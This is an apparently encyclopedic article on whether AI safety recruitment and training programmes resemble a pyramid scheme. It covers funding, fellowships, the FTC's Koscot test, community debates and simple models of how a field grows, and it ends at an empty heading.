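# The pyramid-scheme criticism of AI safety recruitment

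## How AI safety recruits and trains people, and what a pyramid scheme is

AI safety research is work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, whether because people misuse them or lose control of them. Some of it is technical, such as testing models and finding ways to supervise them, and some is policy work on the rules companies and governments should follow.

In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working full time on AI safety in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. It credits much of that growth to field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding or supporting people so they can work on AI safety. A field-builder is someone who does this as their main job. Direct work is the research or policy work itself.

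Some critics compare AI safety recruitment to a pyramid scheme because, they say, its training programmes mostly produce field-builders, who then recruit more field-builders. Judging the comparison requires knowing how newcomers get into AI safety and what a pyramid scheme is.

### From student group to first job

Hanna is a hypothetical computer science student at an American university. Her route into AI safety is common, though many people skip steps or join mid-career. Field-builders call the full route the talent pipeline.

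Hanna first learns about AI safety in a student-run group at her university. Only 37 of the top 100 US universities have such a group, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to found them. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work and now called Coefficient Giving, used to fund the groups directly. In July 2025 it handed that job to Kairos, a field-building nonprofit. Kairos gives a new group $500 at the start and a budget later, and pairs its organisers with more experienced ones. Among the organisers, only some graduate students get a stipend. Kairos pays its own staff salaries, also with money from Coefficient Giving. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and twelve by the time of the announcement, and it aimed to have eighteen by the end of the year.

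Next Hanna takes an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven and has reached more than 7,000 people, according to 80,000 Hours. BlueDot's money comes from the same source. Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started, lists a grant to BlueDot of about $25.6 million over three years, which Open Philanthropy recommended.

The course teaches her what the problems are, but she has still done no research. For that she applies to SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs beginners with a mentor for a three-month remote project. A mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises newcomers, usually alongside their own research. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing on the Effective Altruism website, describes SPAR as a volunteer programme that takes 5 to 20 hours a week for the beginner and 2 to 10 for the mentor. Kairos also runs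 SPAR, so Coefficient Giving's grant covers SPAR's staff. The latest round drew 6,000 applications for somewhat more than 500 places, up from 2,400 applications six months earlier.

After completing a project, Hanna wins a place on a fellowship, a programme in which a newcomer works full time or nearly so under a mentor for some weeks or months. Hers is MATS, which has 631 alumni. Fellows in the next cohort will spend twelve weeks in Berkeley or London and receive $6,400 a month, with housing, meals and travel covered and up to $16,000 a month for computing. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from research groups such as Redwood Research. Each fellow also has a research manager, who helps keep the project on track. More than 80% of the fellows who apply to stay on get a further six to twelve months of funding. Open Philanthropy, one of MATS's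 backers, recommended $2.3 million for the research expenses of the winter 2024–25 cohort. MATS is one of many fellowships, and the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, and about 300 as fellows in other kinds of work.

If Hanna takes her first job at an AI company, the company pays her, and if she joins a government institute, taxpayers do. If she joins a research nonprofit, her salary probably comes from the same donors who funded her training. FAR.AI, one such nonprofit, reported in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400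 million in 2025 and those of the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. So one funder has supported Hanna's reading group, course, first project and fellowship, and quite possibly funds her salary too.

At nearly every step, Hanna could have switched to helping run the pipeline, which is the kind of move the critics have in mind. She could have taken over the student group, led discussions on a course, or applied for one of the ten jobs that Kairos advertised in 2026, where generalist salaries start at $105,000. She could also have trained for this work, since MATS opened a Founding and Field-Building track in autumn 2026. SPAR looks for mentors with about the experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, so Hanna could be supervising beginners soon after being one herself. Mentoring alone would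 not make her a field-builder, as long as research remained her main job.

### Pyramid schemes and Ponzi schemes

In a classic pyramid scheme, participants try to make money solely by recruiting new participants, according to *Pyramid Schemes* (2013) by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment fraud. Newcomers pay to join, and their payments go to the people who joined before them.

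The SEC's investor-education page *Ponzi Schemes* defines a Ponzi scheme as a fraud that pays existing investors with money collected from new ones. A pyramid scheme also pays earlier participants this way, but a Ponzi scheme looks like an investment. In the 1920s, Charles Ponzi promised a 50% return within a few months on a supposed trade in international mail coupons. His investors only had to hand over their money and wait. The practical difference, as the Eastern Caribbean securities regulator points out in *Pyramid Scheme*, is that members of a pyramid must recruit others to get paid, while Ponzi investors don't have to recruit anyone.

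Many pyramid schemes also sell something, which makes them harder to recognise. The standard American test for these schemes comes from *In the Matter of Koscot Interplanetary, Inc., et al* (1975), a decision of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Koscot was a cosmetics company in Orlando, Florida. Its lowest-level sellers, called "beauty advisors", bought cosmetics at a discount and sold them to the public. Above them were supervisors, who had paid $2,000 for their position, and distributors, who had paid up to $5,000 for stock and the right to recruit. A distributor who recruited another distributor received $2,650 of the newcomer's $5,000. Recruiting a supervisor earned $700. The Commission found that the big money came from recruiting, not from cosmetics. The judge who first heard the case estimated that Koscot took $44 million from consumers.

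The Commission drew a general description from these facts. Participants in such a scheme pay the company for the right to sell a product and the right to earn, by recruiting, "rewards which are unrelated to sale of the product to ultimate users". The second right makes the scheme unlawful. The Commission called the scheme an elaborate chain letter, because the company tells every entrant that they can get their money back by persuading others to pay, and that has to be false for many entrants.

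Koscot's prices show why. A distributor paid $5,000 and received $2,650 for each new distributor they recruited, so they needed two recruits to recover the full sum through recruitment alone. Each recruit then needed two more, and the rounds of recruits grow from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. Each round is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so whenever recruiting stops, more than half of the participants have recruited nobody.

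In general, if everyone must find *r* recruits, the *n*th level holds *r*ⁿ people, and the lowest level holds about (*r* − 1)/*r* of the whole scheme. The SEC's example uses six recruits each:

| Level | New participants needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 216 |
| 6 | 46,656 |
| 9 | 10,077,696 |
| 11 | 362,797,056 (more than the US population) |
| 13 | 13,060,694,016 (more than the world population) |

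If each participant recruits six others, five in every six participants are always on the bottom level. Requiring fewer recruits only delays the end. With two each, the scheme would need more people than live in the US by level 29. Real schemes stop much sooner because people recruit where they live. Koscot announced quotas for whole states, but its distributors still saturated local markets.

The Commission's lawyers made another argument that matters more for AI safety. They said that when recruiting pays well, the company and its distributors will put their effort into recruiting and neglect retail selling, even if nobody is dishonest. The Commission agreed that the evidence supported this. It concluded that a company that charges distributors for a lucrative right to recruit raises "overwhelming barriers" to building a sound retail business.

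### Where the comparison fails and where it holds

In AI safety, the equivalent of the product is research or policy work, and the end user is the public, which that work should make safer. The recruits are people like Hanna.

The comparison fails as a legal charge. The FTC's test begins with participants who pay to take part, and Hanna never pays. MATS pays her about $19,200 over twelve weeks, and the salaries of the people who recruited and trained her come from donors, who know what they are paying for. In *Koscot*, the Commission barred the company from paying recruiters per head unless the payments depended on retail sales that the recruits actually made, but it noted that the order did not stop the company from paying someone a fixed salary to recruit. By that standard, a programme manager at Kairos is an ordinary employee. The charge against AI safety is about the structure of the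 field and does not allege fraud.

A pyramid scheme collapses when it runs out of new recruits, and AI safety does not have this problem either. Nobody in the field has to recruit others to get their money back, so it could stay the same size for decades and still pay everyone in it. It also has plenty of willing applicants, of whom SPAR accepts roughly one in twelve. If the critics are right, the field has too few useful places for the people it recruits.

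The argument about neglected retail does apply to AI safety. If donors reward a programme for the number of people it brings into the field, a graduate who goes on to recruit counts for as much as one who does research, and the research can suffer even though everyone means well. Field-builders often measure their results in careers. When 80,000 Hours makes the case for BlueDot, it assumes that the courses made each of nearly 1,000 people around 10% more likely to join the field, and it credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That is a reasonable way to estimate a training programme's reach, but it doesn't measure the research those people go on to produce.

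At Koscot, the money was in recruiting. In AI safety, however, 80,000 Hours reports that the median technical role pays more than the median field-building role, and research usually does more for a person's later career. Someone who drifts into field-building is probably not doing it for the money, so a critic needs another explanation, such as a shortage of research posts or a donor's preference for programmes that grow.

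AI safety research is also not sold to the public. The FTC could tie Koscot's recruiting rewards to retail sales because a sale is easy to check and shows that someone outside the scheme wanted the product. Donors fund AI safety research on the public's behalf, and they have to judge its worth from publications, hiring and their own reading. The same is true of most charities and much academic science, so this is hardly damning, but it means the field could produce too little research for some time before anyone was sure of it.

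In *Business Guidance Concerning Multi-Level Marketing*, FTC staff say they look at what a company's pay structure encourages people to do in practice. They say that selling a real and even high-quality product does not clear a company, and that no percentage of sales separates a lawful company from a pyramid. By the same reasoning, the 215 or more publications from MATS do not refute the pyramid-scheme criticism, and finding that a large fraction of a cohort went into field-building would not prove it.

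### Three claims inside the criticism

The word "pyramid" runs together three claims about AI safety, and any one of them could be true without the others.

One claim is that graduates of the programmes mostly become field-builders. This can be tested by tracking what alumni do and measuring the field-builder share, *s*, the fraction of new recruits who become field-builders rather than researchers. The result will depend partly on definitions, since 80,000 Hours counts grantmakers, podcasts and event spaces as field-building, while a critic may mean only student organisers and programme staff.

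Another is that there are too few research posts, meaning paid positions in an organisation or on a grant whose main task is AI safety research. The limit here is absorptive capacity, the number of newcomers that existing organisations can hire and supervise in a year without losing quality. Posts could be scarce even if *s* were zero. The surplus graduates would then move from one fellowship to the next, or leave the field, without recruiting anybody.

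The last claim is that *s* will stay high as the field grows. A new field might well need many trainers at first and fewer later, so a high *s* today could be temporary. The critics need to explain why it would last, for instance because recruiters favour people like themselves or because money follows headcount. A count from a single year cannot show that *s* will stay high, even if it is very high that year. Without support for this claim, critics can say at most that AI safety currently has too many field-builders, which is a staffing problem rather than a pyramid scheme.

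## The criticism: recruits learn to recruit instead of doing research

The pyramid comparison came to AI safety from effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Before about 2023, many people who now work on AI safety got involved through EA, often in a student group.

In 2022 Emma Williamson, a Stanford student who posts as emma-w1, published *Community Builders Spend Too Much Time Community Building* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. "Community builder" was the usual term for a field-builder at the time, and she mostly meant the students who organise university groups. A grant paid her to do community building full time for a summer, and she was an assistant manager at a fund that supported such groups.

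Williamson thought the groups put too much effort into growing and too little into learning about the problems they had formed to solve. She wrote that this could give EA a "Ponzi scheme" vibe on campus, though "pyramid scheme" is closer to what she meant, since investors in a Ponzi scheme don't have to recruit anyone. She also described how well-intentioned students could end up mostly producing more organisers.

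### How a newcomer becomes an organiser

Suppose Hanna had joined a group like the ones Williamson described. The organisers would ask her to help because she was the keenest newcomer of her year. She would book rooms, staff the table at the club fair, design posters, run the introductory reading group and pitch EA one-on-one to strangers, many of whom wouldn't be interested. Williamson guessed that around 70% of the most promising people in a group end up as organisers, and she considered this a waste of their time.

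Interested students look to Hanna to see what a committed member does. They see her recruiting, so they start recruiting too. Williamson worried that these new members would defend the ideas before they had examined them. Students can pass on the habit of outreach much faster than they can pass on knowledge of the actual problems.

Meanwhile, Hanna is giving the group hours she might have spent on a machine learning course or a small project, so she doesn't learn to do research or find out whether she would be any good at it. When she graduates, her only record is in organising, and she takes a job doing more of it. Field-building became her career by default, without anyone pushing her into it, because she had not prepared for another one.

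A former president of the EA group at Columbia University, who resigned and left the movement, has published an account that matches much of Williamson's story. He took the group's introductory course in the spring and asked the organisers how to get more involved. They told him about a conference in San Francisco and a retreat for community builders, and he went to both three months after getting involved. Soon after he came home, he became president. He ran his own retreat for students from four universities, partly because he thought that was what good community builders did, and felt he had failed when none of the participants came away convinced. He also received what he considered an outrageous amount of money for running a student club. But he later gave up organising and planned to spend a year building other skills, so the last step in Williamson's story did not happen to him.

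Williamson claimed that over 60% of organisers spend more than 70–80% of their EA time on marketing in a given semester, and that nearly all of them should spend less than half. At 70–80%, an organiser who spends ten hours a week on marketing has between two and a half and four and a half hours left for learning anything else.

The estimate is weak, as she acknowledged, and she asked for someone to run a proper survey. She had asked other organisers, who each spent about five minutes working out a rough figure, and one of them put it at 90%. She also defined marketing very broadly, including emailing speakers and running introductory courses as well as posters and pitches. One reader objected that most of the harms she listed come from pitching, and that it wasn't true that 60% of organisers spent most of their time on that. Tasks like booking a lecture hall seem unlikely to make anyone a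 worse thinker, though they still take time.

Readers also disputed the claim that organisers don't learn much. The founder of Yale's EA group pointed out that students have classes, and that courses in subjects such as writing, negotiation and the programming language R had taken far more of the founder's time than starting the group did. Another reader noted that running events teaches operations, which is useful in many jobs. Williamson partly agreed but still worried that too many people were heading into operations and community building with nothing else to fall back on. The Yale founder's reply answers the worry about general skills better than the worry about research, since a course in negotiation won't get anyone a research post.

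### Does organising become a default career?

The last step has the most evidence against it. In the *Community building in effective altruism panel discussion*, one panellist said it was hard to keep people in community-building jobs because they usually want to do direct work. People in AI safety report something similar. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for field-building (which her employer, Coefficient Giving, calls capacity-building), argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that the field has too little of it. A commenter on the post thought many people stayed away from field-building because it didn't feel like a real career. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, a defender of the training programmes complained that the programmes have lower status than the research organisations they helped to build.

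None of this quite refutes Williamson, because someone can want a research post, fail to get one, and take an organising job instead. But in that case the cause may be a shortage of research posts, which would exist regardless of what the student groups taught.

Some student organisers go on to do research, while others keep organising. Bergal asked several people in AI safety how they had got there. Ryan Kidd helped run a student group in Queensland during his physics PhD and then came to MATS as a trainee. While there, he sent an organiser a document on how he would improve the programme, and he has co-led it since late 2022. Rachel Weinberg started a university group, took time off to study AI safety, decided research wasn't for her, and founded The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about AI. Gabriel Wu directed Harvard's AI safety student group and now works on alignment at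 OpenAI. Bergal chose these people because they had done well, so their stories show that an organiser can end up in research, but not how often that happens.

### Why each cohort might be weaker

In Williamson's story the group changes Hanna. Some of her readers thought the bigger problem was who joins in the first place.

One of them argued that people attract others like themselves, and imagined two student groups whose websites differ only on the page about their members. The first group's members have interned at organisations that work on catastrophic risks, co-written a paper on cost-effective ways to reduce poverty, and published essays on animal advocacy. The second group's members have done almost nothing like this. This reader was confident that the first group would attract the right people, but suspected that the second would do more harm than good, because students who like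 running groups would join it and attract others like them. Each year's intake could be a little worse than the last, until the group resembled a Ponzi scheme.

Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, gave a more detailed version of the criticism, using two imaginary students at their first EA session. Alice has heard plenty of strange ideas from people who argue well, so she challenges the assumptions. The organisers thank her and carry on without answering. Bob came to university feeling aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do with his life, and he finds the arguments deeply impressive. An organiser whose job is to produce committed members will be tempted to spend the next hour with Bob, perhaps telling him how to become an organiser, while Alice goes home unimpressed. If enough groups make the same choice, the whole movement ends up with fewer people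 who challenge its assumptions. This would be a serious loss for a research field, because questioning assumptions is a large part of research.

Hawking also expected the organisers to grow more alike, because community builders "beget other community builders" who find the same methods convincing. The methods that are easiest to copy will spread fastest.

Hawking's example was a method that produces ten committed recruits a year, two of whom can go on to use it themselves, so the field-builder share, *s*, is only 0.2. If each organiser works for one year and then leaves, one organiser is replaced by two, then four, then eight, and in the fifth year sixteen organisers recruit 160 people. In general, if each organiser recruits *r* people a year, the number of organisers multiplies by *rs* every year, so it grows whenever *rs* is greater than 1.

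A recruiting method can take over a movement even when four out of five recruits do something other than organising, so a growing number of organisers doesn't prove that most recruits become organisers. This weakens the simplest version of the pyramid charge. Hawking's worry still applies, because the method spreads by making organisers and would spread just as fast if the other recruits were no good at research. Rapid growth also leaves a movement full of beginners. If it doubles every year, half its members joined within the past year.

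Funders may make the selection worse. Another of Williamson's readers suspected that funders judged student groups by something like the number of "highly engaged EAs" each one produced. An organiser who wants to raise that number will do a lot of marketing and will especially value recruits who can help with it. Hawking saw this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The movement's leaders wanted careful thinkers and a healthy culture as well as more members, but a student a year into university hears only that there should be more members by the summer.

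*community building solely as a tool for impact creates toxic communities* (ruthgrace, 2022) describes some organisers who labelled the people they met on a scale from "newcomer" to "career-changer" and judged themselves by how far they moved people along it.

It is less clear what funders counted, and the reader who raised the point was guessing. Bergal's post shows part of what the largest AI safety funder looks at. In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked what had influenced their careers. This is better than counting attendance at a reading group, because many respondents were already working on these risks. But the respondents included staff of field-building organisations, and the published results don't separate recruiters from researchers.

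### The charge reaches AI safety

In 2026 a researcher who had once done field-building made a version of this criticism about AI safety itself on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish and argue. Many people new to field-building reason that if they bring in two others like themselves, they have doubled their impact, which the researcher called the classic EA pyramid scheme argument. This reasoning can be right for any one person, but if everybody acted on it, nobody would do the research.

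If Hanna recruits two people who each recruit two more, the field has seven people and may still have no research. At *s* = 1, that remains true however fast the field grows. This extreme case shows that the value of recruiting depends on what the recruits do next, though nobody claims that *s* is close to 1 in AI safety. Supporters of field-building accept this dependence. Bergal's example of how recruiting can beat doing the work yourself is a friend who goes into direct work for the rest of their life.

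Most of the LessWrong post concerns field-builders who have never done research. The researcher argued that they can't guide other people through it because so much of what a beginner needs to know is hard to write down. In the researcher's view, a guide should have had a research bet fail, or spent a year on a project they couldn't explain to anyone.

The researcher had seen people struggle without such guidance. Some who had taken BlueDot's introductory course thought a few more courses would make them researchers. Becoming one was much harder than they expected, and they got stuck between the course and programmes like MATS. A couple of them lost interest in AI safety. Some MATS graduates didn't know what to do next either. The researcher spoke with these people around 2023, and later heard from people who went through introductory programmes in 2026 that the problem remained.

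The second half of the argument is the researcher's view that many field-builders lack "skin in the game", the writer Nassim Taleb's phrase for bearing the consequences of one's own decisions. Suppose a programme trains fifty people for jobs that don't exist. Each of them loses several months, but the programme's staff can still report fifty graduates and may run the same course again next year. The critics need a reason why a bad situation would last, and this argument supplies one. If the people who plan the training are never affected by its failures, they have little cause to change it.

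The researcher also doubts that AI safety is ready for a pipeline. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the term "normal science" for research in a field with settled methods and agreed questions. Training people for such a field is fairly simple because everyone knows where the training should lead. In AI safety, researchers still disagree about what the problem is and which methods might solve it. A field-builder who can't judge who is right will probably send newcomers to established researchers, as SPAR and MATS do. The researcher thinks both are good programmes but fears that they could make the field too uniform. A mentor at an AI company may have odd incentives about what to study, and the people who train there may all pick up the same interests.

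To show why uniformity costs something, the post cites the diversity prediction theorem of Scott Page, who studies collective decision-making. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity whose true value is *θ*. Person *i* guesses *xᵢ*, and the average guess is *x̄*. Then

(*x̄* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

The left side is the squared error of the group's average. The first term on the right is the average squared error of its members, and the second measures how much they disagree. If the true value is 10 and two people guess 6 and 14, each is off by 4 but their average is exactly right. If both guess 14, each is off by 4 and so is their average. When the members' own accuracy stays the same, a group that disagrees more has a more accurate average.

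The theorem is always true, but it applies only loosely to research. Nobody averages research projects together, and more varied recruits help only if they are about as good as the people they replace. Still, the theorem gives a reason to worry about recruiters who choose people like themselves, even if everyone they choose is capable.

The post's evidence is limited to one person's experience and a few conversations. The researcher did not compare programmes run by researchers with those run by other people, and conceded that psychiatrists help patients whose troubles they have never had. A field-builder commenting elsewhere on LessWrong offered some support, observing that people with a strong understanding of research had built the most influential AI safety organisations. The same commenter thought the field should make more use of teams that pair researchers with non-researchers. That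 would be less demanding than making every field-builder do research first.

### Recruiting by doing the work

Williamson wanted organisers to do things that would help their own careers, and to invite other students to join in. They could pick apart a research paper together, enter a forecasting competition, spend a few hours a week on one problem that interests them, or take an internship in the kind of work they hope to do. She also suggested a film night with videos by Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube. When someone asks what the club does, the organiser can invite them to one of these activities instead of giving a pitch.

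If this worked, the mechanisms the critics describe would lead new members to research instead of recruiting. New members would still copy the organisers, but the organisers would be learning to do research. The group would still attract people like its current members, who would be people who enjoy research. One of Williamson's readers said that the people who had best motivated them to work on hard problems were working on those problems themselves. If an organiser calls a problem the most important in the world but doesn't work on it, new members may wonder why.

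The LessWrong researcher advised field-builders to take a break, spend six months on some strange research, and then come back. Anyone who wants to run an incubator for new organisations, the researcher said, should first spend a year starting an organisation. The researcher's examples to follow were Principles of Intelligence and the Alignment of Complex Systems Group, which bring ideas from other disciplines into AI safety. Their staff did research themselves, so they could tell which outside researchers had promising ideas. The researcher admitted to being biased, as someone who works on similar topics and knows people at both organisations.

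Several student organisers answered that Williamson's remedy assumes a group already exists. One thought a group needed at least three committed members before they could teach each other much. Until then, if the most enthusiastic person doesn't advertise, probably nobody will. A newcomer who joins a discussion of a technical report may understand none of it and never come back. Another reader regretted having once refused to organise a group. Building skills had seemed more valuable, and they had greatly underestimated how many students would be interested.

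Encouraging members to move into direct work also risks leaving no one to run the group. One reader had organised a biosecurity group whose core members built up their skills, moved on to direct work, and let the group lapse. The organiser called this "not a bad outcome", and it was good for those members, but the next students to get interested in biosecurity had no such group to join.

One organiser proposed that a new group should recruit hard until it has a solid core and no longer needs marketing, then turn to building skills. This applies the argument that a young field must train its trainers first to a single group. Williamson could accept most of the proposal, since her complaint fits established groups best.

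One reader made a more direct challenge, arguing that students who are good at outreach often achieve more through it than in their later jobs, and that someone who spends fifteen hours a week on it probably gets more than three times as much done as someone who spends five. Many of the organisers who had recruited the most people had made the group their main focus outside their studies and had little involvement in direct projects. The reader admitted that these organisers were exceptional and well connected, that recruiting had been easier for them, and that they had put some students off. Another participant remembered some of them as rather obsessed with the underlying problems, and asked whether anyone had seriously tried spending 60% of their time on learning and 40% on outreach.

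Without that comparison, it's hard to say whether these organisers succeeded because they focused on recruiting or because they were unusually talented. In practice, the two sides' positions were fairly close. The defender of outreach wanted two or three people in each group to concentrate on it while everyone else prepared for direct work. In a group of thirty, that would make about one member in ten mainly a recruiter. The other participant thought full-time professionals could handle the mass outreach. The defender conceded that, if they did, students should plausibly put building skills and planning their careers first by default.

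### Should field-builders be a separate profession?

Williamson was writing about students, but at about the same time another EA Forum writer made a similar argument about professionals. This writer thought many people imagined EA as two camps, one doing direct work and the other recruiting for it. The writer argued that specialisation usually helps, but that direct work is complicated, and recruiters who seldom talk to the people doing it won't know what it needs. The writer wanted a single camp centred on direct work. People would move between research and recruiting during their careers, and recruiters would spend at least 20% of their time studying what direct work requires, which could mean ten weeks a year or one year in every five. The writer admitted that the 20% figure was arbitrary and was open to arguments for 12% or 30%.

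Several professional field-builders thought that spending 20% of their time on direct work was too much. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy had found it useful to think hard about the problems early on, but now spent more like 5–10% of the time keeping up with them. For years, AI safety researchers had described the same ideal recruit to this grantmaker: very clever, hard-working, extremely good at something like mathematics or computer science, and in sympathy with the team's goals. Following the latest research disputes would hardly ever have changed a grant. A manager at 80,000 Hours pointed out that staff in a larger team may have only 30–60% of their time free for their main project, and direct work would take up a third to two thirds of that. Someone on the team behind the EA Forum, who read technical papers during flights, said that it mostly helped with making TikToks about obscure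 theorems.

Not everyone agreed. One person who worked on LessWrong thought that never having been an alignment researcher might turn out to be the main reason they failed to make the site matter.

The post's original title said there was no separate community-building track, which was untrue because such jobs existed. The writer conceded that this was partly an aspiration and retitled the post to ask people not to have a separate camp. The writer also came to think that the right amount of time depends on how much a person decides. A caterer at a conference needs no opinion about AI research. Someone who chooses which marketing campaigns to run could go below 20%, though preferably not below 10%, and someone who sets an organisation's strategy should do more.

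This milder position is easier to defend than the LessWrong researcher's. All sides in the 2022 discussion agreed that people who plan field-building should know what direct work needs, and most thought planners could learn this by reading and talking to researchers. The LessWrong researcher says planners must also have done research and sometimes failed at it. That may be true, but so far only a handful of examples support it.

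Researchers can also do more of the recruiting themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disagrees with the pyramid critics and told Bergal that the field does too little field-building. But he particularly wants more of it to come from people in direct work, who he thinks should spend a larger share of their time on it. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, already encourages staff to take part. The commitment can be small. In *Consider scaling people*, jasminexli suggests short calls with beginners, finding candidates for organisations that are hiring, and passing on a job to someone who would do it better. If a hundred researchers each gave two hours a week, they would do as much field-building as five full-time staff without adding any field-builders, but the field would lose 200 hours of research a week.

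## The defence that a young field must first train its trainers

Some defenders of AI safety's training programmes expect the field-builder share, *s*, to fall as the field grows. They think a young field should put much of its effort into recruiting and training, then shift towards research once it has enough people.

### Growth now, research later

The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), when very few people worked on AI safety. He expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years away, so he thought early researchers could easily work on the wrong thing. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then find that regulation mattered more or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought recruiting supporters and raising money were safer, because both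 can go to whatever turns out to matter.

Ord guessed that research done at the time could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, but that an hour spent building the movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement building to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical work.

He still wanted some research early on. Some problems have stages that must be done in order, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Early results can also show whether a risk is real and win over academics. One reader added that a movement that only talks about doing research will attract people who like talking about it. Williamson made much the same complaint about student groups eight years later.

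MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, has a different reason for training trainers. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety has too few senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. It wants to develop people who can work increasingly independently and "eventually mentor others", so that the field can take in more newcomers. These mentors would still be researchers, so MATS could achieve this with *s* close to zero. Its argument therefore supports training programmes but doesn't defend a field made up mostly of field-builders.

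Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, comes closer to Ord's position. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he argued that the field needs "multiplicative capacity, not just marginal hires" to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years. By his figures, applications for MATS fellowships were growing 80% a year, while the amount of research talent at work was growing only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times larger after eight years. Growing tenfold would take 33% a year, and a hundredfold 78%. Kidd acknowledged that he has a conflict of interest as a field-builder.

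### How the field-builder share affects growth

A small model, made for this reference and not taken from the defenders, illustrates how recruiting can be worthwhile and when it stops being so. The model ignores any limit on the number of research posts.

Let *B* be the number of field-builders and *R* the number of researchers. Each field-builder brings in *g* recruits a year. A share *s* of the recruits become field-builders and the rest become researchers. Every year a fraction *d* of each group leaves. The two groups then change at these rates:

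*B*′ = *sgB* − *dB*

*R*′ = (1 − *s*)*gB* − *dR*

The first equation means that the number of field-builders grows at a rate of *sg* − *d* a year. To find the balance between the groups, let *x* = *R*/*B* be the number of researchers per field-builder. By the quotient rule,

*x*′ = *R*′/*B* − *x*(*B*′/*B*) = (1 − *s*)*g* − *sgx*

The exit rate cancels out because people leave both groups equally fast. The ratio stops changing when *x*′ = 0, at *x* = (1 − *s*)/*s*. In the long run, the number of researchers per field-builder depends only on the share of recruits who go into field-building. Better recruiting makes the field grow faster but doesn't change this ratio.

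The table shows a field that starts with one field-builder and no researchers. Each field-builder recruits one person a year (*g* = 1), and a tenth of the people leave each year (*d* = 0.1). Growth rates are continuously compounded.

| Field-builder share, *s* | Long-run researchers to field-builders | Long-run growth a year | Researchers after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
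| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | none | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 40% | 2.6 | 6.8 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 1 to 9 | 80% | 1.1 | 6.0 | 331 |

At *s* = 0.9, the field has nine recruiters for every researcher, as the critics describe. It has the fewest researchers after three years, but after ten it has nearly sixty times as many as the field that sent nine in ten recruits straight into research. A high ratio of recruiters to researchers therefore doesn't prove that a field is wasting its people.

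The field's actual growth rate isn't enough to determine *s* either. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* describes roughly thirtyfold growth between 2017 and 2025, which works out at about 43% a year with continuous compounding. That is close to the middle row of the table, but a lower *s* with more recruits per field-builder would give the same figure. Public interest in AI also brought in people no field-builder had recruited.

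### When recruits should start doing research

Now suppose the field has a deadline, *T*, after which safety research comes too late to help. Nobody leaves before then, and the aim is to complete as many research-years as possible, where a research-year is one researcher working for one year.

Suppose too that people keep the role they start in. Hanna, the student from the earlier example, joins with *τ* years left. As a researcher she would contribute *τ* research-years. As a field-builder she would bring in *g* people a year, and anyone who joined with *u* years left could contribute *u* research-years. If all her recruits became researchers, their total would be

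∫₀^*τ* *gu* d*u* = *gτ*²/2

This is larger than *τ* when *τ* is greater than 2/*g*. If more than 2/*g* years remain, Hanna should become a field-builder. Some of her recruits might also do better as field-builders, which strengthens the case. If less time remains, she should do research, and so should anyone who joins after her. The best plan is therefore to make every recruit a field-builder until 2/*g* years before the deadline, and every recruit after that a researcher. If each field-builder brings in one recruit per year, the switch comes two years before the deadline.

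The field has no researchers until the last 2/*g* years. During those years, the *B* field-builders bring in *gB* researchers a year, or 2*B* in total, so the field ends with two researchers for every field-builder. Even under the best possible plan, a third of its people never do any research.

The switch comes later if people can change roles freely. Suppose *τ* years are left. If Hanna does research, she adds one research-year per year. If she recruits instead, she brings in *g* people a year, each of whom can do *τ* years of research, so she adds *gτ* research-years per year. Recruiting is better as long as *gτ* is greater than 1, and better still if the recruits have time to recruit others. So everyone should recruit until 1/*g* years before the deadline and then do research. With *g* = 1, that leaves only the final year for research.

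Starting from one person, this plan produces *e*^(*gT* − 1)/*g* research-years, while the best plan with fixed roles produces 2*e*^(*gT* − 2)/*g*. Letting people switch roles therefore produces 36% more research, whatever the deadline. With a ten-year deadline and *g* = 1, the totals are about 8,100 and 5,960 research-years, compared with ten if the founder had only done research.

No real movement could keep up this growth, but the calculation supports Ord's reasoning. Under these assumptions, a field should put off nearly all its research and would look like a pyramid scheme for most of its existence.

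### What would have to be true

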